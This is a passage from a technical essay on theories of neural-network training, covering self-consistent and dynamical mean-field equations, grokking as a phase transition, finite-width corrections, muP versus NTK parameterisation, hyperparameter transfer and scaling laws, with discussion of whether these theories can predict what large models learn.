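With a = y²/n, the solution expands to 1 + a − a² + 2a³ − 5a⁴ + …, which diverges when a exceeds ¼. At y² = n, the partial sums through orders one to four are 2, 1, 3 and −2, while the solution is 1.618. Starting from G = 1 and repeatedly inserting the latest value on the right side of the equation gives 2, 1.5, 1.667, 1.6 and 1.625, which approach the solution. In a network of width 100, the true average of G is between 1.61 and 1.62. The equation therefore contains every term of the series in y²/n and still works when the series diverges.

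In this case, the first-order formula for noisy training gives a shift of (y² − 1)/n, but the self-consistent equation has no term corresponding to the −1/n. The equation sums the terms in which a large label offsets each power of 1/n and drops those that stay small in a wide network however large the label is.

### From one number to a whole kernel

Physicists use the name order parameter for a quantity, such as G, that can stand in for the details of many neurons. With P training examples, a linear network with one hidden layer still needs only one. *Lecture notes* shows that the hidden layer affects the distribution of outputs only through a single number Q, which multiplies the whole initial kernel K. If y is now the list of labels, the argument above gives

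Q = 1 − P/n + yᵀK⁻¹y/(nQ).

This takes little more computation than inverting one matrix, and the procedure extends to deeper networks layer by layer. But kernel-scaling theories like this one leave out the changes of direction through which feature learning affects noise-free predictions.

Kernel adaptation allows the direction to change. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use a version that Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel had developed for networks with one hidden layer. The order parameters are the kernel Q and the average errors e on the training examples. If σ² is the noise in the outputs and s the variance of each output weight without data, the equations are

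e = σ²(Q + σ²I)⁻¹y,

p(w) ∝ p₀(w) exp[(s/2σ⁴)(Σ_α e_α φ(w·x_α))²],

Q_αβ = ns ⟨φ(w·x_α) φ(w·x_β)⟩.

The first equation is kernel regression with the kernel Q. The second gives the distribution of a neuron's input weights w, which starts from the untrained distribution p₀ and favours neurons whose activations match the remaining errors. The third averages over this distribution to get the kernel, which must equal Q in the first equation. Each round of the calculation inverts a P × P matrix, which takes about P³ operations, and averages over weights that are no longer Gaussian. The calculation does not depend on the number of training steps, because the theory describes only the distribution that noisy training reaches in the long run. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, acknowledge doubts about the assumption that training reaches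 this distribution in a reasonable time, but they find good support for it in quantities such as the outputs and preactivations.

In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) connected the two approaches in a "multi-scale adaptive" theory. Their theory needs only the most probable value of the order parameters in the mean-field parameterisation, as in the example with G, but requires additional correction terms in the standard parameterisation. They also found that, in a linear network, a rescaled kernel can predict the average output even though the hidden representations change direction. A theory can therefore predict outputs correctly without describing how the features changed.

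### The outputs of finite convolutional networks

One can also write self-consistent equations for the outputs instead of the weights. Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, showed that the average finite network behaves like kernel regression trained on altered labels, with the alteration at each new input added back to the prediction. For training example ν, the alteration is

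Δy_ν = Σ_r 1/(r−1)! Σ κ(ν, α₁, …, α_{r−1}) (e_{α₁}/σ²) ⋯ (e_{α_{r−1}}/σ²).

Here κ is the order-r cumulant of the untrained outputs, r runs from 3 to infinity, and the inner sum runs over all choices of training examples. Naveh and colleagues' first-order formula keeps only the fourth cumulant and takes the errors from infinite-width theory. The self-consistent version uses the finite network's errors, which themselves depend on the altered labels.

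For most networks nobody knows all the cumulants. Naveh and Ringel found them for a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer, n channels and d input numbers, which learns from a teacher with a single filter. Let α be the fraction of the target that the average trained network fails to learn, and write x = αP/σ². For large training sets, the sum over cumulants becomes

x³/(nd²) + x⁵/(n²d³) + x⁷/(n³d⁴) + … = [x³/(nd²)] / [1 − x²/(nd)].

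The fourth cumulant gives the first term, the sixth gives the second, and so on, so the closed form on the right sums infinitely many orders in 1/n. It diverges at x² = nd. As the number of channels falls from a very large value, α changes continuously and cannot cross this point, so it stays below σ²√(nd)/P. For a given noise level, the number of examples the network needs is therefore proportional to √(nd), compared with d for kernel regression. When the network has learned little, α is close to 1, and the terms of the series stop shrinking when P reaches σ²√(nd). First-order theory therefore becomes unreliable at about the amount of data where the finite network begins to gain its advantage.

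Naveh and Ringel trained such networks on 62, 200 and 650 examples, with inputs of 225, 900 and 3,600 numbers. These training sets are too small for kernel regression to do well. The predicted α agreed well with the trained networks, even with few channels, and the agreement improved with larger training sets. They took a constant in the calculation from the actual errors of kernel regression on the same data, so the prediction was not entirely from first principles.

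The theory also predicted when the teacher's filter becomes detectable in a single trained network. Averaged over many networks, the covariance of the learned filters contains some signal from the teacher's filter at any finite number of channels. In a single network with many channels, random variation hides this signal. Below a critical number of channels, 473 in the paper's example, one eigenvalue of the covariance separates from the rest, and its eigenvector points partly along the teacher's filter. The measured threshold was very close to 473. This is a prediction about the features of an individual network, but a limited one, because the network is linear and has only one feature to learn.

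In a second example, both φ and the target are quadratic. The finite network needs only about 2d examples, while kernel regression needs on the order of d². Solving the self-consistent equations numerically reproduced the 2d threshold.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Grokking usually refers to a network performing poorly on test data for a long time during training and then improving suddenly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel studied a similar jump that can occur across fully trained networks as the noise, the width or the amount of data changes.

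Their network has one hidden layer with the activation function erf. The target depends on a single direction w* in the input space, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part with coefficient −0.3. Let Φ be the overlap between a neuron's input weights and w*. For large networks the self-consistent equations reduce to a probability for this one number, proportional to exp(−d S(Φ)), with

S(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)(Φ²/D)(b − 2cΦ²/D)², where D = 1 + 2(σ_w² + Φ²).

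The constant σ_w² sets the size of the untrained weights, and b and c are the parts of the linear and cubic components that the network has not yet learned. The first term penalises large overlaps. The second favours neurons that reduce the error, and its strength is u = P²s/(σ⁴d).

When u is small, S has one low point, at Φ = 0, and all neurons fluctuate around it. Since c is negative, the reward at first grows faster than Φ², which can create two more low points near Φ = ±1. At u ≈ 30.2 these become as low as the one at zero. A fraction of the neurons then moves to them, and the network starts to learn the cubic part. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Water vapour condensing into liquid is another example, and the neurons near ±1 correspond to the first droplets. "First-order" here means a jump between separate states, not an order in 1/n.

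A power series in 1/d could not have predicted the jump. Before the transition, the probability that a neuron is near Φ = 1 is about exp(−d × gap), where the gap is the difference in S between the two low points. Every term in the 1/d expansion of such an exponential is zero. Self-consistent theory does more than sum the series here, because it compares states that an expansion around Φ = 0 cannot reach.

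Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on ensembles of 200 trained networks. The smallest networks had 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 training examples. With their settings, u reaches 30.2 when σ² is about 0.18. The transition appeared there and was sharper in larger networks. Kernel regression would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it treats all cubic functions of 150 inputs as equally likely. The finite network first finds the direction w* from the linear part, which is easy to learn, and then reuses it for the cubic part.

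They also applied the theory to modular addition, the task on which He and colleagues found neurons that trace cosine waves. The same kind of transition occurs, and the neurons in the new state also follow cosine waves. This calculation is less direct evidence about grokking because it uses every possible pair of numbers as training data and an artificial form of weight decay to keep the equations simple. In both cases, the main calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. That calculation explains why a feature appears suddenly, but not why the network fits its training data long before that.

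### How much data a feature needs

In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) applied a similar theory to parity, where each input is +1 or −1 and the target is the product of a few of them. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, using noisy gradient descent. In the theory, every neuron is an independent draw from one shared distribution and responds only to the average effect of the others. The order parameter is how much of the target the average network has learned. The neurons' distribution depends on this amount, and the amount calculated from that distribution has to match it.

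This theory predicted roughly how much data the networks needed before they started to learn, but greatly underestimated how quickly they improved afterwards. In the trained networks, neurons that started out slightly better aligned with the relevant inputs received larger updates, and as they became more aligned, they left less error for the others to correct. A few neurons ended up strongly aligned while most stayed near their starting point.

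Göring and colleagues then gave each input its own adjustable weight variance, so that the theory could strengthen relevant inputs and suppress the rest. The revised theory matched the test errors quantitatively across training-set sizes and noise levels. This is encouraging, but they added the mechanism after seeing where the first version failed. We would need to see it predict results on a different task in advance before relying on it for new cases.

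Solving such equations for every new architecture is laborious. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) instead estimates how the required amount of data grows with the size of the network and its input. The estimate starts from the tiny probability that an untrained network already resembles the target. Each training example can raise the logarithm of this probability by only a limited amount, so the number of examples must be at least proportional to minus the logarithm of the initial probability. If that probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and each example adds at most ½ to its logarithm, training needs at least 2,000 examples.

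To estimate the probability, they compare a few ways in which a random network could resemble the target and pick the most probable. Consider a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, learning a cubic function of one direction. If no neurons specialise, the negative log-probability is of order d³. If M neurons in the second layer specialise on the direction, each contributes d, but the output then contributes only n₂/M. The total Md + n₂/M is smallest at M = √(n₂/d), where it is of order √(n₂d). If neurons in the first layer specialise instead, and the whole second layer aligns slightly with the target, the negative log-probability is of order (n₁n₂d)^(1/3).

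For a network as wide as its input, with d = n₁ = n₂ = 1,000, the penalty for lazy learning is a billion, and the penalty for either kind of specialisation is about a thousand, ignoring constants. The required data should therefore grow in proportion to d, and experiments confirmed this. The theory also predicts that widening only the first layer eventually moves specialisation from the first layer to the second. In the trained networks, as n₁ increased, the number of specialised neurons in the first layer at first grew as (n₁/d)^(1/3), as predicted, and then specialisation moved to the second layer.

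Rubin and colleagues applied the same method to an attention layer, the component with which language models combine information from different positions in a text. For a cubic target, they predicted that the required data would grow as the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long would need twice the data. Simulations matched this prediction. They believe that existing analytical methods could not handle either this case or the network with two hidden layers. They cite work from 2025 by Barbier and others that treats deep networks in more detail, but say it is too complex to yield simple scaling laws.

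These estimates come closer to the third target, the particular features one network learns, than anything in first-order theory. They predict which layer will learn a feature and how the number of neurons involved grows, but not which neurons. They are only proportionalities, so a developer would have to fit the constants in small experiments before predicting an actual number of examples. The researcher also has to propose the candidate features. This is easy with an artificial target, but the features that matter most for safety may be ones nobody has thought of.

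### Following training through time

Dynamical mean-field theory describes the whole of training, whereas the Bayesian theories describe only its end. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived it for infinitely wide deep networks, with the same constant γ₀ that Graldi and colleagues used to represent the strength of feature learning.

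With one hidden layer, the theory tracks a single typical neuron. Let h_α(t) be its preactivation on training example α at time t, z(t) its output weight, e_β(t) = y_β − f_β(t) the remaining error on example β, and K_αβ the similarity between two inputs. Then

h_α(t) = u_α + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_β e_β(s) K_αβ φ′(h_β(s)) z(s) ds,

z(t) = r + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_β e_β(s) φ(h_β(s)) ds.

The starting values u_α and r are Gaussian. Different neurons have different starting values but share the same errors. Averaging over neurons gives two kernels,

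Φ_αβ = ⟨φ(h_α)φ(h_β)⟩ and G_αβ = ⟨φ′(h_α)φ′(h_β)z²⟩,

and, for squared error, these determine how the errors shrink:

de_α/dt = −Σ_β (Φ_αβ + G_αβ K_αβ) e_β.

The neurons depend on the errors, the errors on the kernels, and the kernels on the neurons. Deeper networks need such kernels for every layer and every pair of times, plus two more sets of order parameters for correlations between forward and backward signals. To solve the equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, use them to simulate a large sample of neurons, average over the sample to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

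For a linear network with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal inputs, they found a closed-form solution. Training multiplies the hidden kernel by √(1 + γ₀²y²) in the direction of the labels, where y is now the Euclidean norm of the label vector, and leaves the other directions unchanged. With γ₀² = 1/n, this equals the growth factor of the exactly solved network with one training example. Its expansion, 1 + γ₀²y²/2 − γ₀⁴y⁴/8 + …, converges over the same limited range as before. Dynamical mean-field theory thus sums all the terms that describe feature learning. The terms that describe variation between random initialisations vanish at infinite width.

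They compared the theory with perturbation theory on a linear network with five hidden layers of width 1,000, trained on 100 examples. At γ₀ = 1, an expansion to order γ₀² predicted neither the loss nor the kernels correctly, while the full theory matched both. In a tanh network with three hidden layers of width 2,500, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, the theory also reproduced the distribution of preactivations at the end of training. At widths of about 500 and above, the kernels of such networks agreed almost perfectly with the theory. The predicted distribution of preactivations describes features statistically, in that it gives the proportion of neurons that respond to an image in a given way but does not identify them.

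### The cost of a solution

The table compares Bordelon and Pehlevan's estimates of how many operations are needed to follow the kernels for T training steps. The last column uses 100 examples, 1,000 steps and a width of 1,000, and leaves out constant factors.

| Calculation | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training one network | Pn²T | 10¹¹ |
| Frozen kernel | P² | 10⁴ |
| Leading-order perturbation theory | P⁴T | 10¹¹ |
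| Dynamical mean-field theory | P³T³ | 10¹⁵ |

A developer could use the computation needed for one solution to train about ten thousand networks of this size and measure whatever the theory predicts. The theory takes less computation than training only when the width is much greater than the number of examples multiplied by the number of steps. Ringel and colleagues say a common pitfall of the field is to offer "solutions" that may take more computation than the training itself.

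Some shortcuts reduce the computation. For deep linear networks, the equations become algebraic and need no sampling of neurons. Bordelon and Pehlevan also cite work by others in which a modified form of gradient descent made an infinite-width theory computable on the whole of CIFAR-10. Predicting how results scale takes even less computation and can be done without solving the equations. For example, the theory implies that wide networks with the same γ₀ should train in the same way whatever their exact width. This held to a good approximation for convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels trained to tell boats from planes.

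### Perturbation theory around a network that learns features

Describing the differences between seeds requires finite width, which brings back the expansion in 1/n. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, expand around the solution of dynamical mean-field theory instead of around a frozen kernel. Feature learning can then be arbitrarily strong, because only the deviation from infinite width has to be small.

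In their derivation, the probability of a set of order parameters q is proportional to exp(nS(q)) for a known function S. The infinite-width solution is the point where S is stationary. Near that point, the order parameters are approximately Gaussian, and their covariance is 1/n times the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of −S. This covariance includes the variance of the predictions across seeds.

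Lazy training on a single example shows how such variation develops. At infinite width the error is e(t) = ye^(−λt), where λ is the kernel. In a finite network λ varies between seeds with variance κ/n, and a small change δ in λ changes the error by −yte^(−λt)δ. The variance of the error is therefore

(κ/n) y² t² e^(−2λt).

It rises until t = 1/λ and then falls to zero as every network fits the example. With feature learning, the error also affects the kernel, so their fluctuations have to be calculated together.

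Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the full calculation on 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, trained on one example, and the measured variances closely matched the theory. Stronger feature learning made the variance of the training error peak earlier and at a lower value, and reduced the variation that remained at a test input after training. In Roberts and Yaida's theory, the ratio L/n controls both feature learning and variation between seeds. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, γ₀ controls feature learning and n controls variation, so a developer can increase one without the other. The benefit is less uniform in deeper networks. In a depth-four linear network, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, although it reduced the kernel's final variation relative to its mean.

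The new expansion also works at large learning rates. For one training example and a finite step size, the infinite-width equations have the same form as the catapult equations of Lewkowycz and colleagues, with γ₀² in place of 1/n. They therefore include the sudden drop in the kernel that first-order theory could not describe. They also reproduce the edge of stability. During this phase, the variance between seeds shrank both in the theory and in networks of width 500.

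With P training examples, errors fluctuate in P directions, and in a linear network with one hidden layer of width n, the total variance grows as P/n. The leading correction therefore fails again when P becomes comparable to n. Bordelon and Pehlevan saw signs of this in convolutional networks with ReLU trained on CIFAR-10, using eight seeds at each width. Narrower networks learned more slowly, even after averaging over seeds. The learning rate fitted to the loss curves changed in proportion to 1/n in wide networks, as expected, but higher-order corrections became visible below about 100 channels. They did not calculate the size of the effect from the theory, so the experiment tests only how the effect depends on width.

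A calculation for such a network would be computationally infeasible anyway, because the matrix of second derivatives has about P⁴T⁴ entries, or 10²⁰ for 100 examples (P) and 1,000 steps (T).

### Simple data and typical cases

Most of the successful quantitative tests used Gaussian inputs, a handful of images or a target with one known direction. These choices let researchers replace sums over examples with integrals and reduce a distribution over thousands of weights to one or two numbers. Natural images and text contain many features, which share and compete for neurons. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel list these interactions among the problems their method does not yet address, along with the general treatment of transformers, the architecture of most language models.

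The equations can make predictions for inputs unlike the training data. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, for instance, the measure of success can use test inputs from a different distribution than the training data. But someone has to specify that distribution, and an average over it can be accurate even when the prediction for a rare input is badly wrong. The experiments described here hardly test predictions for rare inputs, since they mostly compare averages over networks, neurons or ordinary inputs.

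Ringel and colleagues give a reason to expect that theories of this kind will continue to describe typical cases. If a simple linear equation described trained transformers, transformers would be equivalent to linear models, which have never performed as well. They compare the problem to 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is very hard to solve in general. Statistical physics can accurately predict the ratio of constraints to variables at which large random puzzles become easy, because it averages over many puzzles instead of solving any one. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model has a problem like solving one particular puzzle.

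## Observations of large models: are they in the range where the expansion works?

The successes so far come mostly from small networks and simple data. A public dispute about whether they carry over to large models began in 2022, when a researcher writing as jylin04 summarised Roberts and Yaida's book in a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. A critic objected in the comments, and Roberts and Yaida replied.

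The critic first objected that the book assumes the NTK parameterisation. Under muP, the critic argued, networks learn features at any width and keep improving as they grow, so a theory of the NTK parameterisation would describe only networks whose designers had chosen badly. Roberts and Yaida replied that practitioners commonly use something close to the NTK parameterisation. They also said that the book's formula for a trained network does not apply to muP networks because these are strongly coupled, meaning that later terms of the expansion matter as much as the first. They joked that choosing muP would therefore be a mistake for anyone interested in safety.

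The critic also argued that the expansion is accurate only near the frozen-kernel limit, where a network learns few features. The theory would then become more predictive only as the designer made the network less capable. Roberts and Yaida replied that many practical networks perform well with a depth-to-width ratio, L/n, of 0.01 to 0.1. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 0.008. The neglected terms are of order (L/n)², or about 0.006% for GPT-3.

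The critic is right about the theory, because in the NTK parameterisation L/n measures both the amount of feature learning and the error of the expansion. But a small change in the kernel might be enough for a network to perform well. We can't settle this without knowing whether L/n measures how far a large model's kernel moves.

### What L/n measures in a transformer

L/n probably overstates the problem for transformers at initialisation. Each transformer block reads a normalised copy of a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to the stream. Suppose the stream starts as a random Gaussian vector and each block is a single random matrix, scaled to turn any normalised vector into n independent standard Gaussian numbers. Because of the normalisation, each block's output has the same distribution whatever the earlier blocks did. The final stream is therefore a sum of independent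 Gaussian vectors, and its squared length, divided by its mean, has variance 2/n at every depth. In a plain linear network, this variance is (1 + 2/n)^L − 1. With GPT-3's dimensions, the variance is 1.6% for the plain network and 0.016% for the residual one.

Each head in an attention block compares two positions in a text through a dot product over C numbers, where C is the width divided by the number of heads. With random weights, this dot product has the same form as the output of a linear network with one hidden layer of C neurons, so its average fourth power exceeds the Gaussian value by a fraction 2/C. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, used C = 64 in all their language models and widened them by adding heads, so the excess stays at about 3% at any width.

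Training matters more than either of these effects. In the experiments with noisy training, the corrections depended on the number of examples divided by the width. The largest models that Dey and colleagues trained had about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings and saw 20 tokens per parameter, for a total of more than 30 billion tokens. At their best shape, these models were 1,984 wide, so the ratio of tokens to width was about 15 million. Tokens are not independent examples, and the corrections shrink once kernel regression can learn the target, but few people would expect kernel regression with a random network's kernel to learn English.

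Large training steps are another problem. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* reports that image networks behave much as networks do at the edge of stability, which suggests that their kernels change substantially. The book's formula also does not cover AdamW, the optimiser usually used to train language models, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

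The error of 0.006% is therefore at best an estimate for GPT-3 before training. It says very little about the trained model.

### The same shape can be weakly or strongly coupled

*Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) shows how the NTK parameterisation and muP are related. It requires that signals in the hidden layers of a fully connected network keep their size as the width n grows, and that every layer contribute equally to the NTK. The output can start small because it can still grow during training. These requirements leave one free number s between 0 and 1. Relative to the NTK parameterisation, the variance of the output weights shrinks by a factor of nˢ, and the learning rate of all the other weights rises by the same factor. Setting s = 0 gives the NTK parameterisation and s = 1 gives muP.

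The leading change in the kernel is then of order

γ = L/n^(1−s).

The exactly solved linear network shows where the power of n comes from. Shrinking the output weights multiplies the output by n^(−s/2), so the weights must fit a label that is effectively n^(s/2) times larger. This changes y²/n to y²/n^(1−s). The table gives γ for a fully connected network with the width and depth of GPT-3, ignoring constants.

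| s | γ for width 12,288 and 96 layers |
|---|---|
| 0 (NTK parameterisation) | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 9.1 |
| 1 (muP) | 96 |

GPT-3 is not fully connected, so these values are not estimates for it. They do show that a network's shape alone cannot settle the dispute. Settling it also requires knowing how the developers scaled the weights and learning rates, which the leading laboratories generally don't publish for their strongest models. Roberts and Yaida told their critic that the NTK parameterisation was close to common practice. Yaida was more cautious in a paper from about the same time, writing that practitioners followed neither parameterisation systematically and mostly gave all weights the same learning rate.

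The variation between random networks stays of order L/n for every s, while feature learning grows with γ. At s = 0, γ equals L/n. At an intermediate value such as s = 0.5, a network with ten layers and a width of 10,000 has a γ of 0.1 and an L/n of 0.001. Such a network could learn a moderate amount and vary little between seeds, and perturbation theory could still describe it. Yaida doubts that any one value of s will be best for every problem.

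### Which shapes and scalings train best

Roberts and Yaida took the small depth-to-width ratios of successful networks as indirect evidence that the optimal ratio lies where their expansion works. But this evidence is flawed. Dey and colleagues explain that the practice of making language models about 100 times wider than they are deep goes back to a 2020 study by Kaplan and others. That study used a parameterisation that puts deep models at a disadvantage, because a learning rate tuned on a shallow model is wrong for a deep one.

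Dey and colleagues repeated the comparison with better scaling rules. These are the shapes that did best:

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Width | Layers | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 512 | 16 | 0.031 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 24 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,984 | 32 | 0.016 |

The best ratios still fall between 0.01 and 0.1 and get smaller as models grow, so Roberts and Yaida were right about the shapes. But the choice of ratio matters less than people had thought. Under the best scaling rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 0.085 came within 1% of the lowest loss.

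That scaling rule is bad news for the expansion. In these models each block's output is multiplied by L^(−α) before it joins the residual stream. Dey and colleagues compared α = 0.5 with α = 1 and explained the difference with a toy network of width one, in which a block multiplies the stream h by two weights:

h(next) = h + L^(−α) w₂w₁h.

For the whole network to change by a fixed amount, each weight must move by order L^(α−1). The part of the block's change that is linear in these movements is then of order L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L. The part that contains the product of both movements is of order L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the second part to the first is L^(α−1). When α = 0.5, this ratio is about 0.1 in a network of 100 layers and keeps falling with depth, so each block is nearly linear in its own weights, or lazy. When α = 1, the ratio stays at order one and each block is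 fully nonlinear in its weights.

The nonlinear version, with α = 1, trained better. The learning rate that suited a two-layer model also suited one with 128 layers. To reach the same loss at 1.5 billion parameters, this version needed 11.8% less compute than muP without depth scaling when the model had the best shape, and 34.4% less when it had 179 layers. The version with α = 0.5 needed more compute than muP in both cases. Dey and colleagues offer laziness only as one possible explanation, but the result fits the critic's view that good scaling rules move networks away from the range where expansions work. Co-author Boris Hanin also worked with Roberts and Yaida on their book.

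An earlier test on images gave a different result. Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, calculated the sizes of signals and gradients in each part of a transformer and derived how the initial weights and learning rates should scale with width. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each scaling rule. NTK scaling beat the usual uniform learning rate, but the halfway rule, s = 0.5, did best, and muP did worst. With a width of 768 and 12 layers, γ at s = 0.5 is about 0.4, so the coupling is neither clearly weak nor clearly strong.

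The improvement came from raising the learning rate about a thousandfold for the positional embeddings, the trainable numbers that mark each patch's position in the image. For most other weights, the best learning rate under the NTK scaling was almost the same as under the uniform one. All the networks had the same width, so the experiment did not test how the rules behave as models grow. Dinan and colleagues call their results for language models more mixed.

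Their theory also stops at leading order. They left out the finite-width corrections because they were not needed for the scaling rules and would have made the paper four times as long. The experiment therefore supports using the leading-order theory to choose learning rates, but it does not test the 1/n expansion.

### Whether networks of different widths learn the same thing

If an infinitely wide network is a good model of a real one, then real networks of different large widths should behave alike. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* tested this under muP, with residual networks on images and transformers on text. The experimenters approximated the infinite network with the widest one they could train.

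The width needed for agreement depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks with 128 channels followed nearly the same loss curve as wider ones for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks needed about 512 channels to agree with wider ones for four passes. Transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass. Developers use all of these widths in practice.

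The agreement extended beyond the loss. As the networks became wider, they gave increasingly similar scores to the correct answer on individual test images and words. Their kernels, attention patterns and distributions of preactivations across neurons also converged. In the image networks, the preactivation distribution was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, so the convergence included structure learned during training. Networks in the NTK parameterisation did not show this consistency.

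This is good evidence for the critic's preferred starting point, an infinite network that learns features. It also helps developers, who can train a narrower model first and study it. But knowing that two networks agree doesn't let anyone predict what either will learn. The comparison also averaged over the test set, and language models trained from different seeds agree least on rare tokens.

On the harder tasks the agreement faded over time. Narrow networks fell behind wide ones, and wider networks kept up for longer. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the random variation between seeds, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. The shortfall is therefore mostly a systematic effect of width, which a theory of averages ought to be able to predict.

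First-order theory predicts that this shortfall is proportional to 1/n. The experimenters fitted the loss near the end of training to a constant plus a term proportional to n^(−β). The fits were excellent, but β depended on the task and differed significantly from 1. The experimenters conclude that perturbation theory around the infinite-width limit does not describe these models late in training. Their conclusion concerns expansions around the feature-learning limit, such as Bordelon and Pehlevan's, but Roberts and Yaida's expansion around a frozen kernel is also a series in whole powers of 1/n at fixed depth. I know of no more direct evidence against the expansion from measurements on realistic tasks.

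### What the transfer of learning rates tests

The main practical success of this theory is hyperparameter transfer. A developer tunes settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuses them on a large one, which saves a lot of compute. Under muP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the model gets wider.

In the simplest case, which is exactly solvable, width drops out of the catapult equations in the mean-field parameterisation, so networks of different widths with the same starting output and kernel train identically and have the same best learning rate. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) extends the result to deep linear networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes proving it for general networks as an open problem, and warns that small width-dependent terms can accumulate over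 long training and shift the best learning rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) treats growing training length as a major challenge even for shallow linear networks.

However, successful transfer is weak evidence that two models have learned similar functions, because a learning rate can transfer almost perfectly even when the functions differ noticeably. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the learning rate, so halving the error in the learning rate cuts the extra loss to about a quarter. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) finds that the extra loss from using a small model's settings usually shrinks much faster with width than the difference in loss between the small model and an infinitely wide one.

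Learning rates can also transfer for reasons outside the theory. muP assumes that each weight update lines up with the activations it acts on, so that n small contributions add up to something of order n instead of √n. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds that this holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, transfer works best with a form of weight decay whose strength does not depend on the learning rate. It fails with the standard form, even though that form keeps to muP's prescribed update sizes throughout. Some architectures need new rules. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that learning rates transferred in nGPT, a transformer that normalises its weights and activations, only after a change to its parameterisation.

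### Real networks as approximations to an infinite one

Most of this work relies on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinitely large model. They compare this to solving a heat-flow equation on a computer, where the program divides space and time into a grid and a finer grid gives a smaller error. Width and depth, and perhaps the amount of data and the learning rate, would correspond to the fineness of the grid.

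If the hypothesis is true, finite size should generally make a network worse, and its only benefit should be to save data, memory, time or compute. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that no other method could provide would refute it. The width experiments produced one possible candidate. When the experimenters gave half of the training images wrong labels and trained for many passes, averages of narrower networks sometimes beat averages of wider ones. This result alone doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the narrower networks may just have memorised fewer of the wrong labels, and stopping a wide network's training early might have the same effect.

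The hypothesis is also hard to test because nobody has made it precise. It could refer to any of several infinite models. In deep residual networks, α = 0.5 and α = 1 lead to different limits, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which matters more. Developers also increase training data along with parameter count, whereas the width experiments compared networks after the same amount of training. An infinitely wide network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so it can't be used to explain how the loss of real models depends on their size.

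The first-order expansion may fail even if the hypothesis is correct. A coarse grid approximates the true flow of heat, but its error need not be small or follow the simplest formula. The measured values of β suggest that the expansion has a similar problem in large models late in training.

### Scaling laws

Researchers predict large models' loss on new text better than any other quantity in these models. Within one family of architectures, the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Solvable models reproduce these power laws, and the simplest of these models can be worked out in a few lines.

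Take a network with a frozen kernel, trained on a fresh stream of data. Its error splits into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel, and the loss after time t is

loss(t) = Σₖ cₖ² exp(−2λₖt),

where λₖ is the eigenvalue of pattern k and cₖ² is the share of the target that lies along it. Suppose both follow power laws, with λₖ = k^(−a) and cₖ² = k^(−b), where b is greater than 1. By time t the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) patterns. The rest add up to a loss proportional to

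t^(−(b−1)/a).

A network of width n with random features can represent only about n patterns, however long it trains, so its loss levels off at roughly n^(−(b−1)). With a = 2 and b = 1.5, training 16 times longer halves the loss, and so does making a fully trained network four times wider. Width begins to matter when t^(1/a) is about n, so with a = 2, doubling the width quadruples how long the network's loss stays close to that of an infinitely wide one.

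In this toy model, much as in the width experiments, narrow and wide networks agree at first, the narrow ones fall behind later, and the final exponent depends on the task. The model's kernel never changes, so the 1/n expansion can fail even without feature learning. The correction to any one pattern may be small, but the number of patterns that matter keeps growing until it reaches the width.

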